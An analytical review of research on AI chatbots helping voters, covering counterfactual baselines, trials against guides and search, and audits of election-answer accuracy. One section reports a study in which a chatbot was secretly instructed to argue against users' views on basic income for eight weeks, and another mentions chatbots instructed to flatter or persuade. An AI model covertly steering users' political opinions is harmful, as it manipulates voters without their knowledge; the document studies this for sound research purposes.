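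Nearly all of the gain comes from people who would otherwise have done nothing. If the assistant could recognise the people who would have read the guide and persuade them to read it, the gain would rise to 4.6 points. If instead the county advertised the assistant on the cover of its guide, and the mix of users changed to 40 percent searchers, 50 percent guide readers and 10 percent who would have done nothing, the gain would be 0.8 − 2.0 + 1.2, which is zero. The gain would disappear without any change in the assistant, because more of its users would have done better with the guide.

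Kline and Walters found a similar pattern in Head Start, with larger gains among children whose families were less likely to enrol them. They therefore expected outreach to new families to make the programme more effective. An assistant might also do the most good among people who are hard to reach.

The formula compares the same people under two conditions, which a survey can't do. People who read voter guides tend to already know more about politics. If a survey finds that guide readers vote correctly more often than chatbot users, the difference could be due to what the readers already knew rather than to the guide.

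A lottery solves this problem and also lets researchers estimate the share of users drawn from each alternative. Suppose researchers offer a random half of a group of voters access to an assistant. Compared with the other half, use of the assistant is 40 percentage points higher, reliance on search is 20 points lower, reliance on the guide is 8 points lower, and the share doing nothing is 12 points lower. Dividing each fall by 40 shows that, of the people who used the assistant because of the offer, 50 percent would otherwise have relied on search, 20 percent would have relied on the guide, and 30 percent would have done nothing. Kline and Walters got their 34 percent in the same way. The method assumes that the offer moves people only into the assistant. This assumption fails if the assistant sends some of its users on to the voter guide, which might be one of the best things it could do.

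A count of correct votes also leaves out the money and time that the alternatives take. In Kline and Walters's calculation, Head Start's benefits roughly equal its costs before subtracting the public money saved on other preschools, and are nearly twice its costs afterward. If an assistant took ten minutes to do only as well as Ruth's evening of searching, its effect in the table would be zero, even though it saved her most of the evening.

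### What people would otherwise use

Nobody has yet measured these shares for voters who use chatbots. The nearest evidence is a survey by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. In the four days after the July 2024 general election, they asked 2,499 British adults where they had got political information over the previous four weeks.

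| Source | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| Television | 54% |
| Social media | 36% |
| Websites | 33% |
| Internet search | 29% |
| Radio | 28% |
| Newspapers | 27% |
| AI chatbots | 9% |

These figures can't go straight into the formula. They add up to 216 percent because people used more than one source, so for many people the alternative to a chatbot is a combination, such as television and a newspaper. A chatbot may also add to that combination without replacing any of it. And the survey describes all voters, while the formula depends on what chatbot users would have done otherwise.

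Still, the survey shows that one comparison isn't enough. Luettgau and colleagues' randomised trials compared chatbots with internet search, which fewer than a third of the people in their survey had used. Nearly twice as many had used television. Television is a reasonable source for a national election, but Ruth won't learn about her school board candidates from it, so she may have no alternative to an assistant for that race.

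What people would have done without an assistant also depends on what they ask it for. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.30 million chatbot conversations. Most of these users wanted something practical, such as information, a draft or help with an official document. Zu suggests that such requests might otherwise have gone to search engines, agency websites, other people "or nowhere at all". The 3.9 percent is not an estimate of how often people ask about elections, because the conversations come from public collections that don't represent all users and Zu counts a question about a government benefit as political.

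### Conversations in experiments and in ordinary use

Most experiments with political chatbots assign people to have a conversation, but in ordinary use people have to start one themselves, and many never do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this difference affects persuasion.

Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single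 conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the gap arose because the chatbot had few opportunities to make the argument. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers, worried by how rarely the subject arose, had added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. But even people who received the argument moved much less than those who had the open conversation, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert mention was only 54 words, compared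 with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. That comparison isn't randomised, and the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey that would have shown how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. The true gap is probably smaller than ten to one, though still large.

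The study is about persuasion rather than help with a ballot, but its lesson about assigned conversations applies to both. Suppose a trial finds that an assistant raises voters' quiz scores by 10 points compared with no help. If 8 percent of the electorate use such an assistant, the electorate's average score rises by at most 0.8 points, and by less if some users would have learned the same facts elsewhere.

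A trial could also understate the effect on people who do ask. Ruth wanted to know about Measure C, while a trial participant may be asking because a researcher is paying her. A commenter on Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* makes this argument and suggests that people look things up when they are still unsure and therefore easier to influence.

The content of a conversation also depends on the user. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine a therapist and an internet troll both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it, so they have different conversations. Random assignment measures the effect of being given that chatbot, but not the effect of a rude conversation. Similarly, a trial that gives people a list of good questions to ask about their ballots can't show what happens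 to people who have to think of their own.

Velez and colleagues also counted how often their participants talked about the midterms without being asked to. A keyword search found mentions of the midterms in 1,501 of 202,521 conversations, or 0.74 percent. Similarly, Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and politics, reports that about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026 were about politics. Only 3 percent of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

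Such percentages show that elections are a small part of what people do with chatbots, but not that few voters consult chatbots about elections. Ruth might talk to a chatbot 200 times in a year and only once about her ballot. That conversation would be half a percent of her chatbot use, but it could be all the research she does on her ballot. If each of the 1,501 conversations had come from a different participant, nearly half of the participants would have had one. The count also stops at the end of September, before most people have a ballot.

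### When the alternatives are poor or changing

A mediocre assistant can seem good enough when it is judged against a realistic baseline. Ruth knows nothing about the school board race, so she would guess right half the time. An assistant that is right 55 percent of the time has a positive effect, but a very small one. Where local news is worse, voters know less to begin with, so a company can more easily claim that its assistant helped them.

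The alternative to an assistant also changes over time. The share of American adults who had used a chatbot rose from about a third in 2024 to about half in June 2026, according to Pew figures reported by the news site CyberScoop. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with searching without AI, but acknowledge that most search engines now provide AI features such as summaries. A trial that compared a chatbot with today's search would partly compare one AI system with another, so it might find no difference even if AI had greatly changed what voters know.

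Early studies of Head Start mostly compared it with care at home. By 2002, many more children had access to other public preschools, and Kline and Walters suggest that this may help explain why a later experiment found smaller effects.

Assistants could also make the alternatives worse. In the table's example, suppose that over ten years so many people switch to assistants that the county stops printing its guide and the local newspaper closes. People who would have read the guide now do nothing, and get 60 percent of their votes right. Without the newspaper's articles, searchers drop from 70 to 66 percent. The baseline falls from 68.2 to 63 percent. The assistant relied on the same articles, so its users drop from 72 to 67 percent. Its measured effect rises from 3.8 to 4 points, although voters choose worse than they did before there were assistants.

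An experiment that randomly gave some voters access to the assistant wouldn't detect this, because the voters without access would live in the same county with no newspaper. Researchers could compare counties where people took up assistants at different times, or keep using the old baseline of 68.2 percent, which puts the assistant's effect at −1.2 points. But using the old baseline would attribute to assistants everything that has gone wrong in the meantime, including the newspaper's closure, which might have happened anyway.

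This is a reason to report two baselines, one for what users would do today and another for what they did before assistants were common. I don't think it is a reason to go back to comparing assistants with perfection, since that would show the decline but not its cause.

### The best assistant that could be built

An assistant can also be compared with a better one that its makers could build at a reasonable cost. Suppose users of the better assistant would vote correctly 80 percent of the time, 11.8 points above the baseline in the table. The existing assistant's 3.8-point gain is about a third of that, so it helps its users, but its makers could do much better.

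Some improvements are clearly feasible because developers have already made them. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes a chatbot built for the 2024 American election and tested on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Its users rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. This shows that restricting a chatbot to vetted sources is practical, though not that its users voted better. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* explains that Claude's training data stops at a certain date, so it needs web search to find recent news about candidates. The company used more than 600 prompts to test whether questions about the midterms triggered a search. If an assistant can search but answers a question about this year's candidates from memory, the resulting errors are avoidable.

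Other gaps look easy to close. CyberScoop describes a study in which chatbots linked to a state election website less than 40 percent of the time, although the researchers considered such a link the most important measure of usefulness to voters.

A "feasible" standard can become a perfect one if critics list every good feature they can imagine and ignore the cost, which is Demsetz's free lunch fallacy. A fair rule would be to count a feature only if some assistant already has it at a similar price, or if a trial has shown that it works. The theory of the second best also applies here, because an assistant that combined the best feature of each of its rivals might be worse than any of them, for example if long lists of sources made people stop reading. The benchmark should therefore be a whole assistant that someone has tested.

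Which comparison matters most depends on the decision. A legislator considering a ban on chatbots discussing elections needs to know what users would do instead. In the invented example, a ban would lead to a loss of 3.8 points. A company planning its next version should look at the best feasible assistant. If Ruth has the county's guide at hand and is willing to read it, the assistant's 12-point advantage over doing nothing is irrelevant to her, because she would do better with the guide.

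## What have experiments found when chatbots replace search, guides and questionnaires?

California mails its voters an official guide to the measures on the state ballot, and the November 2024 guide was 144 pages long. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025) compared the digital version of this guide with a chatbot that answered questions from it. In the formula for an assistant's overall effect, this comparison measures the difference for only one group, the people who would otherwise have read the guide. The guide is a demanding baseline, because many voters use something worse or nothing.

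### Finding the answer

The researchers recruited 1,463 Californians in October 2024 and assigned each person one measure, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could read the guide's pages in a window beside the survey questions. The other half had BallotBot in that window instead. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and retrieved its answers from the guide.

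Everyone took a five-question quiz with the source open and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide. The other three were in-depth, with answers further on. The BallotBot figures in the table are the guide group's averages plus the effects that Ash and colleagues estimated.

| Outcome | Guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
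| Basic questions correct | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions correct | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Confident errors on in-depth questions | 24.8% | 11.2% |
| Time spent on the participant's own question | 25 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Found an answer to their own question | 73.4% | 73.5% |
| Opened the source for another measure | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Correct a week later, without the source | 66.2% | 65.9% |

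Chatbot users scored 13.7 points higher than guide readers on in-depth questions, an 18 percent improvement that cut the error rate by more than half. On basic questions the chatbot made no detectable difference, probably because facts on the first page of a document are easy to find.

BallotBot users also answered in-depth questions faster, saving about 7 seconds out of 68. But when Ash and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the times, which gives very slow answers less influence, the saving was no longer distinguishable from zero. BallotBot users were slower on the basic questions in both analyses.

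About 35 percent of the messages that participants sent to BallotBot were quiz questions they had pasted in, which made the chatbot's task easier. For those questions, the score mostly measures whether BallotBot could find the answer. Ruth won't be given a question about how long the county will take to repay the Measure C debt, so either she has to think of it herself or the assistant has to bring it up.

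In another part of the trial, closer to her situation, participants wrote down one to three questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote, before they saw either source. Later they could look for the answers, without pay. BallotBot users spent 80 percent longer on this, which Ash and colleagues count as engagement. But they found an answer no more often than guide readers did, so the extra time could also mean that the chatbot was a slower way to find one. The number of people who went on to look at another measure is better evidence of curiosity, though almost nine in ten BallotBot users didn't.

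Downs's theory of rational ignorance suggests also measuring how burdensome learning seems to voters. Ash and colleagues asked participants how much they would have to be paid to answer one more question, and the average was about 45 cents with either source. Among people who had just seen their quiz score, those who had known little about the measure asked for 6 cents less if they had BallotBot, and those without a college education asked for 12 cents less. BallotBot made no difference among people who hadn't seen their score. Voters may therefore need evidence that a tool works for them before it makes learning seem less burdensome, but the result for people without a college education rests on only 123 participants.

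### Chatbots and search engines

Many more people search the web than read a 144-page guide. The trials by Luettgau and colleagues had 2,858 British participants, but only 1,147 were in the comparison between chatbots and search. The other 1,711 all used GPT-4o, some with versions instructed to flatter or persuade. These instructions had no detectable effect on how much people believed true and false claims.

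In the comparison with search, participants rated how much they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four subjects, using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine, and rated the statements again. Their ratings on the other two subjects showed how much their answers would have changed without any research.

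Doing research with either a chatbot or search made people believe true statements more and false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and chatbots and search differed by 0.02. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average and search users took 20.

These figures don't establish that chatbots and search are equivalent. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 0.09 in favour of search to 0.13 in favour of chatbots, and 0.13 is half the effect of doing the research at all. Establishing equivalence would require the whole range to fall within the negligible zone, but, as they point out, it extends beyond the zone in both directions.

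Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports two nationally representative experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and the other on vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, and about as much as Google users. They did better than Google users on one outcome, comprehension of what they had looked up.

Ash and colleagues tested whether people could extract facts from a source in front of them, and chatbots beat the official guide. Luettgau and colleagues tested what people believed after they had finished reading, and chatbots only matched search. A chatbot has a bigger advantage in the first kind of test, so these results together don't show that search beats the guide.

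### A week later

Six days after the first survey, Ash and colleagues invited everyone back, and 1,169 people returned. They took a similar quiz, this time without the guide or the chatbot. The two groups scored almost the same, and the estimate is precise enough that a difference of more than about 3 or 4 points is unlikely.

BallotBot users remembered about as much as guide readers, although a chatbot had done much of the looking up for them. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that leaving this work to a chatbot will keep voters ignorant. BallotBot users may have retained some of what they learned, but the trial had no group without help, so we can't tell how much either group had learned.

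However, a multiple-choice quiz may miss what people lose by learning from AI. In PsyPost, researchers describe their experiments comparing AI summaries with ordinary web links as ways to learn about topics other than elections. People who used the summaries later wrote shorter and more generic advice. The difference remained when both groups saw the same facts, and also when both used Google but only one group got its AI summary. The researchers think this is because people understand a subject better when they have to put the facts together themselves.

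Adding links to the summaries didn't help. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment with roughly 800 people in which only about one in four clicked on any link.

Ash and colleagues looked for something similar by asking participants in the second survey to explain how they intended to vote. GPT-4 rated the explanations from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 and 0.62 with those of two human raters, whose own ratings correlated at 0.77. BallotBot users' explanations scored 0.17 points lower than guide readers', a difference that could be due to chance.

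About 13 percent of the participants went back to their source during the week. Those who returned to BallotBot scored 9 points higher on the quiz than other BallotBot users, while those who returned to the guide wrote explanations that scored 0.8 points higher than other guide readers'. Ash and colleagues see this as a possible sign that chatbots help people answer questions about a policy without understanding it well enough to argue for a decision. The evidence is thin, because people chose whether to go back, and those who returned to BallotBot also wrote explanations that scored about 0.4 points higher than other BallotBot users'. The difference between 0.8 and 0.4 could be due to chance.

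### Feeling sure

Ruth is more likely to check an answer if she has some doubt about it. Ash and colleagues therefore asked participants how certain they were of each quiz answer and counted how often they were sure of a wrong one. BallotBot cut these confident errors by more than half on in-depth questions, and the researchers conclude that it makes people better at judging their own performance.

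The reported figures don't quite show that BallotBot made people better at noticing their mistakes. If it had, confident errors should have fallen by a larger percentage than errors overall. On in-depth questions, BallotBot reduced confident errors by 55 percent and all errors by 56 percent. The comparison is only approximate, because the reported rate of confident errors among guide readers (24.8 percent) is slightly higher than their rate of all errors (24.3 percent), so the two figures must have different bases. But the simplest reading is that BallotBot users made fewer mistakes and were as sure of the remaining ones as guide readers were of theirs.

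Calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, may still have improved on average. BallotBot users were right more often than guide readers but no more confident, so if people were already overconfident, the gap between their confidence and accuracy narrowed. That is useful, but better average calibration wouldn't help Ruth spot the one false sentence in her summary of Measure C. A better test of that ability would compare people's confidence in their right answers with their confidence in their wrong ones.

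The effect on confident errors had also disappeared a week later, when neither group had its source.

More explanation may make people more confident without teaching them more. *Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people in the United States and India discussed issues such as crime and unemployment with a chatbot. The chatbot had instructions to act as a tutor and guide people through news articles without giving them quiz answers. People gained more confidence when explanation made up a larger share of the chatbot's text, but they didn't gain more knowledge, and the estimated relationship with knowledge was slightly negative.

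Longer conversations were associated with more learning, but only among people whose messages showed reflection ("I realise", "I think") or who already felt able to understand politics. This doesn't show that longer conversations caused the learning, because the researchers didn't randomise how much the chatbot explained. A confused user, for example, may prompt more explanation than someone who already understands. The researchers also didn't compare chatbot users with people who read the same articles on their own.

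### Turnout and votes

After the election, 913 of the Californians told Ash and colleagues whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no detectable effect on turnout, which was already 85 percent for the assigned measure. Ordinary voting advice applications don't appear to raise turnout in randomized experiments either.

The estimated effects on how people voted are much less certain. BallotBot users were more likely to vote yes on all three measures, by 1, 9 and 9 points, but each estimate has a margin of error of more than 10 points. The trial therefore can't rule out a large effect on any of the three.

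An assistant can change how people vote even when a precise estimate of its effect on vote shares is zero. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 10 would have voted yes on Measure C by mistake and another 10 would have voted no by mistake, and the assistant corrects all 20. The yes share stays the same, but 20 more people have voted correctly. An assistant that confused 10 people on each side into voting the wrong way would also leave the yes share unchanged. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare each person's vote with what that person wants.

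In a trial with 2,474 people, Stanford Impact Labs tested a chatbot voter guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of elections. The comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred. This is the most realistic baseline in any of the trials, because it lets people do what they would otherwise have done, or at least what they say they would have done. Chatbot users reported closer alignment between their policy preferences and the candidates they chose, less hostility towards the other party and a stronger intention to vote.

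Stanford Impact Labs' summary omits the size of the gain in alignment and how the team measured it. Alignment can rise because voters switch to a candidate who agrees with them, or because they adopt the views of a candidate they already support, much as the students in Cohen's welfare experiment followed their party. Measuring voters' policy preferences before they use the chatbot would distinguish the two. The result also depends on which policies the measure includes and how it weights them. Lau and Redlawsk's measure of a correct vote includes party and character as well as policy, so a voter who chooses the more honest candidate over the one who shares her views on taxes could lower her alignment and still vote correctly by their standard.

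Semra Sevi of the University of Toronto and colleagues designed another chatbot, the VAA Bot, to replace the questionnaires that European voters use and to give balanced information about where parties stand. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) reports three experiments in which people learned more about the parties' positions, but the effects on which party they preferred and how they rated the parties were weaker. In a University of Toronto news article, Macdonald (2026) describes the participants as nearly 2,900 voters under 35 with no party affiliation, who might seem the easiest people to persuade.

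Stable preferences don't necessarily mean that the VAA Bot failed, because someone who learns where the parties stand may find that her favourite still suits her best. A changed vote doesn't prove success either. *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*, which covers experiments that asked 773 American voters about two Australian politicians they didn't know, treats these questionnaires as a powerful form of influence in their own right.

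### Advice on which party to choose

A voting advice application ends with a ranking of parties, and a general chatbot can produce one too. Atkinson and Saproza (2026) tested this in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* with a simulation in which no voter saw the advice. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the survey answers of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and asked it to recommend a party for each person. The answers covered taxes and public services, immigration, and climate policy, along with how important each issue was to the voter.

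Atkinson and Saproza score how well a party fits a voter as

fit = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

where x is the voter's position on an issue from 1 to 11, z is the party's position according to experts, and w is the issue's importance to the voter from 1 to 5. A perfect match scores 0. Suppose a voter is at 8 on taxes, 4 on immigration and 3 on climate, with weights of 5, 2 and 4. A party at 7, 6 and 4 scores −(5 + 4 + 4) = −13, and a party at 4, 4 and 2 scores −(20 + 0 + 4) = −24. If she voted for the second party and Gemini recommends the first, the advice improves her fit by 11.

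In a slim majority of cases, Gemini recommended a party that fit the person better than the one they had voted for, and in just over 10 percent it recommended one that fit worse. The gains were larger among people with less education and less interest in politics. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that real voters had reasons beyond these three issues. Gemini used only the voters' answers on those issues, and the score depended on the same answers, so almost any sensible rule based only on them would score higher than real votes.

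Gemini and the formula, which works much like an ordinary voting advice application, chose the same party for just under 70 percent of voters. For the rest, a questionnaire whose method they could inspect would have given different advice. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as the formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

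In Japan the error seems to have favoured the left. Researchers gave invented voter profiles to five models from three companies in the last week before the February 2026 election (Stanford FSI, *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, 2026). The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to profiles with left-leaning policy views, although other parties also compete for left-leaning voters. The researchers trace this to the sources the models could access. If they are right, a developer can't fix the problem by shifting a model slightly left or right in every country, because the lean depends on what each country's parties and newspapers make available online.

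### Opinions after a conversation

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge whether chatbots move opinions in the direction that better information would. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then the organisers survey them again. The change in the average answer estimates how the public's views would change if people had time to consider an issue properly.

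The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 people each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of the proposals with the chatbot, which was not told to persuade them, and the rest chatted about travel. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed proposals with the chatbot, but not among those who talked about travel.

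But the chatbot conversations left the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average answers practically unchanged, whereas the deliberative polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. One likely reason is that participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to people who disagree with them, while chatbot users talk only to the chatbot.

The match between averages is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any one person reached the opinion she would have held after deliberating. More than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, a subject that seldom appears on a ballot. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers not to train models to match the polls, since a chatbot could produce the same shift in opinion by quite different means.

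When people's opinions shift after a chatbot conversation, the chatbot's own leanings may not be the cause. In the British trial, researching a subject made people's views somewhat more progressive, by about the same amount with a search engine as with a chatbot.

### What the trials measured

The table sets the trials against three of the five targets. A dash means that the source reports no result.

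| Trial and comparison | Factual knowledge | A vote that fits the voter | Process, including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues: official guide | Better on in-depth questions; no difference after a week | Only turnout and yes or no votes, with no clear effect | Fewer confident errors; explanations about as good |
| Luettgau and colleagues: web search | No detectable difference | – | – |
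| Taylor and Richey: Google or no help | Same as Google; better than no help | – | About as confident as with Google |
| Stanford Impact Labs: preferred sources | – | Closer policy alignment | Less hostility to the other party |
| *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* | Better on party positions | Weaker effects on party preference | – |
| Hewitt and colleagues: chat about travel | – | – | Average opinions moved as in deliberative polls |

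The trials most often measured knowledge, perhaps because a researcher can test it with a quiz in the same session. None tested whether a chatbot makes people better at using shortcuts, such as noticing who pays for a campaign. The VAA Bot did give people information about what parties stand for, which makes a party label a more useful shortcut. No trial measured whether a whole electorate chose better, which would require far more participants.

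The lack of a direct test of correct voting is harder to excuse, because Lau and Redlawsk's briefing-book test would fit easily into a trial like BallotBot's. If 80 percent of chatbot users and 70 percent of guide readers stood by their choice after the briefing, the chatbot would have raised the rate of correct voting by 10 percentage points compared with the guide. Any reluctance to admit a mistake would affect both groups, so it would distort the difference between them less than either group's figure.

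More evidence on process may come from CivicChats, a chatbot for discussing ballot measures. In one of its three modes, it asks users which values underlie their position and what would change their minds. According to the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, a study is comparing all three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. The study assesses how well people understand the ballot measures and the trade-offs involved, how confident they are, and how well they justify their positions.

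### From the trials to today's assistants

The chatbots in the British and Californian trials are about two years old. BallotBot ran on a model that was small even for 2024, and the models in the British trial couldn't search the web. General assistants have since become more accurate. For example, States United's *AI and Elections* found factual error rates of 6.9 and 8.2 percent in answers to voters' questions in late 2025, and no errors in early 2026. A current assistant given the California guide would probably do at least as well as BallotBot on the quiz.

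But Ruth's assistant may not have the official guide. BallotBot could draw only on that guide, and it told users it had no answer to about 11 percent of their messages. A general assistant picks its own sources and will usually find something to offer. That helps if the official documents leave out a fact she needs, but it is a risk in her school board race, where the assistant may have only the candidates' own websites. The results from Germany and Japan also come from fairly recent general models, so making fewer factual errors doesn't guarantee balanced advice.

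Results that depend mainly on how people behave probably carry over better to newer models. People have no more reason to click on links, or to remember a fact they can look up again, when the model is newer. Differences between models also seem to matter less than expected. Luettgau and colleagues saw the same pattern with each of the three model families they tested, and Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences in how their six models changed opinions.

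Another reason for doubt is that the participants were not typical voters. In the BallotBot trial, 80 percent were highly educated and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by three to one. People who agree to use a researcher's chatbot for longer may be even less typical. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters to join their eight-week study, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who joined were more politically engaged than registered voters in general, so they may have had less to learn.

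Trials also give people a narrower task than Ruth's, which was to fill in a whole ballot. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) used a more natural design, in which people used either ChatGPT or Google for informal learning for eight days and kept a diary. An election trial could use the same design in the week before polling day.

The Stanford team plans a trial comparing VoteMate, a nonpartisan assistant that works from the voter's ballot, with other tools that voters use. In a separate audit, the team will compare VoteMate's answers with those of the leading general models. The trial could also include general models by having one group of voters research their ballots with whichever chatbot they already use.

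## When should an assistant's answers be held to an absolute standard?

Ruth's nephew Ben moved to her county in September and asked a chatbot how long he had to register to vote. It told him 13 October. The deadline was 5 October, so when he filled in the form on the 10th, it was too late for him to vote. The company might reply that people who search the web get the date wrong just as often. If so, its chatbot does no harm on average by the formula for an assistant's effect, but Ben would still have reason to feel wronged.

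Audits of chatbots hold answers to an absolute standard. Researchers ask one or more chatbots a fixed set of questions and grade each answer against the correct one, without considering what voters would otherwise have found.

### Two audits of answers about voting

States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries how to register, when elections take place, where to vote and who is running. In autumn 2025, it collected 497 answers to three questions in six states. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 answers to a wider set of questions, mostly about three of those states. The researchers checked the facts against official state election websites.

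The error rate fell from 7 or 8 percent in the first round to zero in the second, but this may mean less than it seems to, because the rounds covered different questions. Partway through the second round, Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned lists of links instead. At least 79 of the 402 answers were lists like this, which can't contain a false deadline. Finding no errors in the written answers, of which there were at most 323, is compatible with a true error rate of about 1 percent. Going by Pew's survey, about 8 million Americans wanted a chatbot's help with registration, polling places or voting by mail in 2026, and 1 percent of them is 80,000 people.

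ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 39.4 percent of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6 percent. Google's lists of links scored zero, which lowered an overall rate that was already below half. That score is harsh because the lists shown to users who weren't signed in contained an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. But the lists had no text indicating which of the nearly ten links a voter should trust.

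ChatGPT also left declared candidates out of 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. Thania Sanchez of States United says in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that a voter who hears about only the Republican and the Democrat may think nobody else is running. Ruth has the full list on her ballot, so the omission would hurt the missing candidates more than it would hurt her.

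The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, set a harder test. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions were ones ordinary voters might ask, and the other five contained false or misleading claims. Before grading the answers to the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote down everything a voter would need to know, including exceptions and pending changes in the law. They chose the states partly because the rules had changed recently or were before the courts, so the results probably look worse than a national average would.

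In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. The share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 61 percent for Meta's Muse Spark to 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In Spanish, the overall share was 55 percent, mostly because answers left out information. The models did much better with the false claims, refuting 91 percent of them in English and endorsing about 1 percent.

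The two audits are consistent because States United mostly asked basic questions, while de la Fuente and colleagues also asked about rules that few voters ever need. In Arizona, for example, voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file have a few days after the election to confirm that the ballot is theirs. Five of the six models gave an old deadline of five business days, which would have been Tuesday 10 November in 2026. The law for that election allowed five calendar days, which ended on Sunday the 8th. A voter who trusted one of those five models and called on Monday would have been too late.

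Some errors do voters less harm. All six models produced a warning, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, though a court had ruled against this in 2025. Someone who believes the warning will write the date carefully and lose nothing. Making a rule sound too strict generally does less harm than making it sound too lenient. But several models listed only registered voters and notaries as eligible witnesses for a Minnesota absentee ballot, when any adult citizen will do, and a voter who knows nobody on that list might give up. An audit would be more useful if it separately counted errors that could lose someone their vote.

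### The case of a wrong deadline

A summary of Measure C can reasonably be defended as no worse than a web search, since no summary can include everything and one that is slightly better than search is still worth having. An answer about a registration deadline should be held to an absolute standard, because the deadline is a single date published by the election office that enforces it. An assistant can look it up or send the voter to the page.

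The best assistant that a company could build at a reasonable cost would get almost every deadline right, so the feasible standard is nearly the same as the perfect one. The necessary features already exist. When States United asked for the nearest polling place, ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2 percent of its answers, compared with 33.6 percent for other questions. It can't determine where a user lives, so it has to send people elsewhere, and it could do the same for deadlines. Claude shows a banner that directs people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The banner is separate from the generated answer, so it works even if the answer is wrong.

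A chatbot's mistakes can also reach far more people than an ordinary person's. Ben's neighbour might mislead him by misremembering the deadline, but five leading models that give the same outdated deadline can mislead voters across Arizona in the same week.

Nothing else in the answer makes up for the mistake. Even if Ben's chatbot described perfectly which documents he needed, that was no use to him after 5 October. Ruth's six correct facts about Measure C, by contrast, might help her more than the one error hurts her.

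The companies can fairly reply that an audit with no comparison can't show net harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant about the deadline and 20 get a wrong date. If 60 of them would have found a wrong date or none without it, the assistant has reduced the number of people without the right date by 40. Neither audit tested how well voters do on their own. Official websites aren't perfect either, and de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to check theirs for stale pages and outdated documents. The trials that compared chatbots with search or an official guide found chatbots about as good or better, though on questions of policy rather than deadlines.

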